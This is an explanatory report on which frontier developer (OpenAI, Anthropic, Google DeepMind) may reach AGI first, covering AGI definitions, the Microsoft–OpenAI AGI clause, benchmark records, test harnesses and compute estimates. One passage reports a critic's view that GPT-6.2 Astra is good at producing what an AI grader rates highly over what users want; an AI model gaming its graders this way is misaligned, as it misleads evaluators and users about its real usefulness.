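# Which company will build AGI first? Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals, 2026–2030

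## What would it mean for a company to produce AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive work. The companies trying to build it are frontier developers, a small group of organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most forecasters expect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to build it first.

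OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now chief executive, and Greg Brockman, now president. It makes the GPT models, which power the ChatGPT assistant. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of the company, as OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*.

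Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and both Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in it. Its models are called Claude.

Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, in 2023. Hassabis runs the combined laboratory, whose main models are called Gemini.

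According to Elbadil's Arabic news report *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), the newest models in November 2026 were GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Neon from Google. Whether any such model makes its developer "first to AGI" depends on what counts as AGI and as being first.

### Five definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, used archived copies to establish that this wording has not changed since at least March 2019. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into breadth, meaning capability across many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning doing that work without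 a person directing every step. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. The charter also makes no exception for physical work, so read literally, its definition includes plumbing and nursing.

In interviews, Hassabis has set a stricter standard, describing AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including invention. A single lasting weakness is therefore enough to disqualify a candidate. One test he has proposed is to give a system only the physics that Einstein had and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Another is whether a system could invent a game as good as Go, not just play Go well.

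*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a scale rather than a single threshold, rating systems by how well they perform and how general they are. An "emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels are set at the 90th percentile, the 99th, and beyond every human. To qualify as general, a system must hold its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper placed ChatGPT at the emerging level in 2023 and judged that no system had reached the competent level, which it considered closest to what most people mean by AGI. It rates systems by what they can do, even if their owners haven't put them to use.

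*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors, defines AGI by the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human abilities, to score ten abilities at 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Because each ability can contribute at most 10%, excellent mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored about 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could keep learning from experience after training.

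Metaculus, a forecasting site, needs criteria that a moderator can apply. Its main question on the arrival date of general AI requires a single system to do four things:

- hold up in a two-hour adversarial Turing test (judges try to tell it from a human) that includes images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body
- average 90% on a large set of academic and professional exam questions, with no subject below 75%
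- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Under these rules, a company could automate every office job and still not have AGI if its system failed the model car test. Metaculus also runs the question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), and any forecast of that kind is only as clear as its criteria.

### Having it, announcing it, proving it

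A company could be first to have AGI in-house, first to announce it, or first to get an independent body to confirm it. These events may happen months apart, and a different company could be first in each.

The date a company first has AGI in-house matters most for what the system can do in the world, because the developer can use it for its own research long before any customer sees it. Outsiders mostly cannot observe that date. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revealed it had a more powerful unreleased model, which had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A comparison of released models that week would have left out the more powerful one.

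In *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME profile published on 26 August (Heath, 2026), Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, put the company at about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) adds that the 80% is an internal estimate with no universal scale behind it. Because the system would be internal, OpenAI could claim to have it without any customer, regulator or competitor being able to check, as TMTPost's analysis *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) points out. In early December, Altman told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. Business Standard's report of the talk, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), contains no claim that the promised AGI exists.

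Announcing AGI is comparatively easy, and it can help a company raise money. TMTPost argues that investors fund whichever company looks closest to AGI, which makes a claim of near-AGI a fundraising tool as well as a scientific statement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings by September 2026. The technology columnist Siegler (2026) says more bluntly in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term. If the first company to announce AGI is considered the winner, the company with the least demanding definition has an advantage over the company with the best model.

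### The expert panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

For a while, independent verification of AGI mattered to a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI" technologies, so somebody would eventually have to decide when AGI had arrived. Willison traces the attempts to settle how to decide this. A 2023 agreement, whose details The Information reported in December 2024, tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could in principle have applied that test, though it has little to do with intelligence.

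The agreement of 28 October 2025 replaced this process with one in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, also ran "until AGI". OpenAI therefore stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from delay, which explains why they wanted a third party. OpenAI's announcement named no panellists and gave no test for them to apply.

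On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been reached, had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended deal in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap.

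Those changes removed the payments and exclusivity that a verdict would have ended. The April announcement does not mention the panel or the rights to research methods. Willison and The Verge both inferred from the wording that the AGI clause was dead. Brockman came closer to confirming this in September, when he told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (The New Stack, quoted by Siegler). The panel has very probably lapsed. If it survives in the unpublished contract, its verdict would affect far less money than in 2025.

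Governments have not taken over the job of deciding what counts as AGI. The American pre-release review that Brockman cited at Astra's launch is voluntary and explicitly gives the government no power to require approval before release, and Europe has no pre-release check, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Even a compulsory safety review would not determine whether a model is AGI.

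### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That day, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (Asianet Newsable) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The launch materials made no formal claim either, according to Business Standard.

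Even the date of the announcement is unclear. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced AGI, but the company had not. Around the same time, Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant piece of marketing (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Then Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman reshared the claim without specifying whether it referred to Astra, its predecessor or its successor (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Because the claim could refer to any of three models, it doesn't give the date needed to establish who was first.

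Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize. It puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions that allow comparison between companies. Business Standard reports that ARC Prize declined to treat the result as proof of AGI because the environments, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. This objection would apply even if everyone accepted the higher score.

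Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, complained that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. By Marcus's count, Astra met one or two of the ten points in his own definition. Brockman said "we're there" about the same model that week.

### Which definitions could a company claim to have met by December 2026?

The "emerging" level in *Levels of AGI* can't identify a winner, because Morris and colleagues assigned it to several companies' chatbots in 2023. Whether any system has reached the "competent" level is debatable. A developer could cite the range of professional work that Astra and its rivals now do, but *Levels of AGI* describes the kind of tests needed without supplying them, so a company would be choosing its own tests.

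OpenAI can make a partial case that it has met its charter's definition of AGI. Once Astra has a goal, it operates software, fills in forms and builds websites largely unaided. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, and all of this is work at a computer. Chen's "80% of the way" was published eight days before Brockman's "we're there", so OpenAI's leaders did not agree that the company had reached AGI. TMTPost proposes a fair test, in which OpenAI would show a system that clearly beats humans on a broad, independently sampled set of economically valuable tasks, and not only in demonstrations the company has picked. The old $100 billion profit test looks further off, since even OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion in the summer of 2026.

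Under the Hendrycks definition, memory is the obstacle. Astra scored 99.9% by carrying its reasoning forward within a game, which is closer to working memory than to learning something and remembering it months later. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated such aids and used the term "capability contortions" for cases where a developer uses a strength, such as a very long input, to hide a missing ability. A company that counts those aids as part of the system will report a higher score than one that does not.

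Hassabis's bar is harder to judge than it was a year ago, because the evidence for machine invention has become much stronger. In November 2026, Zvi credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, in *AI #196*, an issue of his widely read weekly newsletter. Still, a person posed that problem, and to pass Hassabis's Einstein test a system must find the theory for itself. It must also have every capability at once to meet his definition. In the same issue, Zvi calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing, and a week later, in *AI #197*, he judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. One critic's impressions prove little, but a system with even one real gap would not meet an "all capabilities" definition.

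A case for AGI based on computer work alone cannot meet the Metaculus criteria, which include a robot assembly task. The exam and programming parts would be easy for current models, but the assembly would not, and OpenAI's case for Astra includes no evidence about it.

Each company's odds of being first also depend on the definition of AGI. A definition based on economic work favors OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn much of their money from models that write code and do office tasks. Google DeepMind also trains models that control robots, and in November 2026 Google opened Genie 4, which simulates interactive worlds, to outside developers. This broader range of work counts for little under the charter's definition but would help Google considerably under one that includes the model car.

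## Whose models lead now, and how long do leads last?

As of late November 2026, the strongest publicly available model is probably either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 models are close behind and beat both on some tests. A model rarely leads for more than a few months, but OpenAI has often kept the lead for half a year or more by beating its own record before a rival did.

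### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can measure progress in this race for long, because early models score near zero on a hard test and a few years later every leading model scores near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

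The method resembles the one behind IQ tests. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how steeply scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from every result it has. If one model took tests X and Y and another took Y and Z, their results on Y let Epoch place both on the same scale. Results near 0% or 100% have little effect on the estimates because a wide range of capabilities would produce them.

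Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a one-point lead equals roughly 26 days of progress.

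A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some of those results come from developers, who can choose which ones to publish. Epoch reduces this bias by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards, but a developer can still train a model to do well on popular benchmarks.

Old scores also change, because Epoch AI re-estimates all scores when new data arrive. In an earlier edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the later edition, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1, although neither model changed.

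### Who has held the record?

The table groups the record-setting models into unbroken runs by one developer. The scores and dates up to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch's later edition. The last two scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also published by Epoch.

| Developer | Record-setting models (ECI) | Lead began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
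| OpenAI | GPT-4 (126.2) | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), GPT-4o (128.8) | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7) | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 (147.1), o3-pro (147.5), GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
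| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (162.5), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 3 September 2026 | |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch ranked them as the top two models after they came out in November 2026.

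The best-known figure for the speed of these changes comes from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports that a new model took the lead 17 times from February 2024 to the middle of 2026, and that the median record lasted about seven weeks. The table has the same 17 records, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. In eight of them, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. Only nine moved the lead to a different company, and the median run by a single company from February 2024 to September 2026 was 12 weeks.

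From 14 March 2023 to 3 September 2026, OpenAI led for 1,020 of 1,269 days (80%), Anthropic for 210 (17%) and Google for 39 (3%). Counting Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead from 25 March 2025, when Google first offered the model, would move six days from OpenAI to Google, making their totals 1,014 and 45.

GPT-4's first run accounts for about a third of OpenAI's total days in the lead. Excluding those 352 days lowers OpenAI's share, but it still led for 668 of the remaining 917 days, or 73%. The balance was closer from January 2026 to Astra's release, when OpenAI led for 159 days and Anthropic for 86.

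OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend extra computing power on each answer, don't inflate its share. With every Pro model removed from Epoch's list, the lead passes between companies on the same dates, because the ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also beat everything their rivals had released.

The choice of edition matters more. In another table from Epoch AI, Fable 5 scores 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, so Fable 5 never takes the record. That 0.3-point difference moves 84 days from Anthropic to OpenAI, leaving Anthropic with 126 days, or 10% of the total. Even in the later edition, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, and the 90% range around each score is about six points wide. The count can support the claim that OpenAI has led for most of the period, but not a claim about who was ahead in July 2026.

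### How far behind are the followers?

Lag is the calendar time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. It is a better measure than who holds the record, because a company can go a year without holding the record and still be only weeks behind.

Google took 104 days to pass the score of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 103 days to pass that of GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic came within a few hundredths of a point of GPT-5's score after 109 days. OpenAI then set a record of 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, which Anthropic passed 126 days later with Claude Opus 4.7. No Google model released by the end of July 2026, more than seven months after the record, had passed it.

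Google had a slow period because it released several models from its smaller, cheaper Flash line but no new flagship. Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, was its first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Argon scored 53 on the company's index, up from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and level with GPT-6 Astra.

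A company that looks half a year behind may really be that far behind, or it may be about to release a new model. Public scores can't distinguish the two cases until the company releases its next model.

### The releases of autumn 2026

Google first gave Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders, then opened it to developers and paying consumers on 13 October. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice-president at Google DeepMind, announced general access that day in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

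In Google's own comparison, Argon led outright on 12 of 18 benchmarks, Astra on three and Claude Opus 5.5 on two, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Argon's biggest wins were in office work. On a benchmark of legal tasks, it scored 19.6% to Astra's 5.4%. Astra beat Argon by 10.5 percentage points on both FrontierSWE v2, a test of long software projects, and Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research at a computer.

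Argon also ranked first on the Vals Index, which weights professional tasks by each sector's share of the US economy. It scored 68.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0% and Astra at 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*.

Google's rivals responded in less than a month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google had also released Gemini 4 Carbon early that month.

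In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, ahead of the original GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Carbon at 61.2%. Carbon led on the workflow benchmark AutomationBench with 53.9%, ahead of Fable at 51.4% and Astra at 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days too late to be included.

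Google has gone further than Anthropic and OpenAI with physical robots. Its Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But general-purpose models from the other two may not stay far behind in robotics. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, more than double Astra's 29.8%, and beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

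### Different tests, different leaders

Several organisations ranked the new models in November. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports results from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance and AI research itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives the first GDPx ranking of the November models. The Artificial Analysis scores below come from PYMNTS and Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

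| Measure, November 2026 | First place | Behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places | |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | the other leading models, at about 62 |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| Arena, overall | Gemini 4 Carbon (1527) | Gemini 4 Argon (1520) |
| Arena, front-end coding | Claude Fable 5.2 (1822) | Claude Opus 5.5 (1820) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lead on at least one measure. The Arena overall ranking differs from the others. No OpenAI model is in its top ten, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is one point above Fable 5.2, though nobody seriously thinks Opus 4.6 is more capable. Arena voters reward answers they like reading, which matters more for a consumer product than for building AGI.

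Epoch also calculates ECI scores for single fields. In September, Lee found that GPT-6.2 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points below Claude Fable 5.1. Kan and colleagues also judged Astra bad at software engineering, even though it came first overall on GDPx. Anthropic's own figures and the Arena coding votes are consistent with both findings.

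The models seem to rank in the same order on MirrorCode, Epoch's benchmark of long coding tasks. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News noted that Astra was below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's chart. A forum comment is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other results. Anthropic's models are probably better at writing software, and OpenAI's at mathematics.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. These estimates, called time horizons, used to be a natural way to separate closely matched models. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, had already reached that limit, so the tasks are too short to rank later models.

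Astra ranked first at its launch on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called it the best model the foundation had tested, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the size of its lead depends on which of its two scores one uses, 62.7% or 99.9%.

### How a test's set-up changes the score

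Both ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model in different harnesses, the software that surrounds a model during a test and controls what it can see, remember and do. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9%, which OpenAI advertises, came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own software to manage what the model remembers. Rivals don't have access to that software.

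The 62.7% score is the better one for judging which model is better. OpenAI's 99.9% measures what the company can do with everything it has built, which may be more relevant to who reaches AGI first, but it should not be compared with a rival's score on the Standard harness.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. Anthropic's table gives Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, well behind Google. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Astra 69% on its own version of the benchmark, the highest score of any model at the time.

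Leads also depend on effort settings, which let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More reasoning costs more. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with the other top models at 62, as Zvi points out. In most of the charts OpenAI published for GPT-6.2, its models and Anthropic's reached similar maximum scores, but OpenAI's did so at a much lower price. OpenAI chose those charts, so they may not be representative. If the pattern holds more widely, OpenAI can get more work of a given quality from the same budget.

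Zvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, benchmarks that use AI graders will overrate it. Hong's test at Epoch suggests a broader gap between scores and usefulness. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the top two on the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

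### What happens when a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to perfect that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On GraphWalks, a test of handling very long inputs, Argon scored 99.7% and Astra 98.7%. A model that comes second on a saturated test might be slightly worse, or might have lost points because a question was badly written.

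When a test becomes too easy to distinguish the leading models, organisations replace it with a harder one, which can change the rankings. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on 4 September because leading models had saturated it. It also gave more weight to private tests, whose questions developers can't see and train for.

Artificial Analysis changed its index again on 27 October. The new version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and 60% of the total rests on private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. Four weeks earlier, Argon and Astra had tied at 53. Argon fell seven points behind Astra when the tests changed, and no new release from Google or OpenAI accounts for the gap.

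One explanation is that Argon did relatively well on the older, more public tests because Google had optimised for them. Another is that the new version gives more weight to long coding and science tasks, where Astra beat Argon even in Google's own table. The second explanation fits known results without assuming that Google optimised for the tests, so it is probably at least part of the answer.

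### Restricted and internal models

All these rankings leave out models that the testers couldn't use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected partners, who used it to look for software vulnerabilities. Epoch's table of ECI scores has no entry for it. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which Mythos Preview led with a score of 159.2 (Doroshenko, 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*).

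Public scores show OpenAI leading without a break from December 2025 to June 2026, though Anthropic may have led for a few weeks during that time. If Anthropic's scale matches the public one, Mythos Preview was just ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which held the public record at 158.6, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. The scales may not match, because Anthropic uses its own selection of results.

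Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos. The two should have nearly the same general ability, but Fable may refuse tasks in biology or cybersecurity that Mythos would complete. For the Terminal-Bench Science comparison, Anthropic's table used Mythos, which most customers can't buy. Mythos scored 74.6% and Astra scored 68.1%.

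The larger unknown is how capable the companies' internal models are. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI has done so at least twice recently, with the mathematics model it revealed days after Astra's launch and GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it shelved.

An older case shows how much release delays can affect the record. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. In between, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and held the ECI record for 16 days. The released version of o3 scored about 2.5 points higher than Gemini. If the version OpenAI had in December was already that good, Gemini was the best model available outside OpenAI that spring, but not the best in the world.

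Delays like this one are longer than most leads. Nearly four months passed between o3's announcement and its release, while the typical record lasts seven weeks. A two-point lead on the ECI, such as Astra's over Fable 5.1 in September, equals about seven weeks of progress. If one company holds its models back two months longer than another, that alone could reverse their public ranking.

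## Who has the computing power and money to last until 2030?

Google is the most likely of the three to be able to pay for frontier AI until 2030, because it can use income from its large advertising business. Anthropic came close to covering its operating costs in 2026, but it has promised to pay its suppliers many times its yearly revenue. OpenAI may have had more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025, but in the summer of 2026 it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, so it depends on investors to keep operating.

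### What the chips are for

A developer needs computing power, or compute, to train new models, to run the experiments that help researchers decide what to train, and to serve customers. More chips let a company test more ideas at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

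Anthropic uses the same chips for research and for serving customers. Its share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (covered in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Customers want more compute than Anthropic can supply, so it loses revenue when it gives chips to researchers and slows its research when it serves more customers.

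Developers use several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Each Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to real performance, which also depends on the task.

Most of the companies that own AI chips do not train the best models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents out much of that to other companies and uses some for products such as search and advertising, so Google DeepMind gets only part of it. The compute a developer uses is therefore a better measure of what it can do today than the compute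 it owns. Ownership matters more later, because the owner decides who gets the chips when a contract ends.

### How much compute each developer had

Epoch's estimates for December 2025 include all the computing power a developer used for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI, is the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
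|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and DeepMind's likely share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and the lab's likely share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its Colossus data centres in Memphis |

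The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's own disclosures, which put its year-end capacity at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

The first problem is that the 1.9 GW could be the power for the computing equipment alone or for the whole building, including cooling. Epoch gives a 90% probability that it is for the equipment alone. After allowing for rounding and other errors, its median estimate for the equipment is 1.95 GW.

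If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 GW would run about 1.3 million of them, since each takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so with only GB200s the same power would give about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips it added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. That mix works out at roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

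1,950 MW × 890 ≈ 1.74 million H100-equivalents

As a second method, Epoch divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices and got 1.64 million. Because two mostly independent methods agree, OpenAI's figure is the most trustworthy of the three.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. About half of Anthropic's capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the newest Nvidia chips, so Epoch counts each megawatt as about 865 H100-equivalents. The size of Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana supports a total of around a million H100-equivalents. The campus, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 by itself, and Anthropic rented more from both Amazon and Google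 elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's computing power is hard to estimate because it depends on how Google divides its chips internally. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which averages to 46%. DeepMind's range in the table is wide because its share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. It could have had anywhere from not much more than half of OpenAI's total to well over that total.

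### Growth since December 2025

These estimates were out of date by the autumn of 2026. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in TPUs between July and September, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier.

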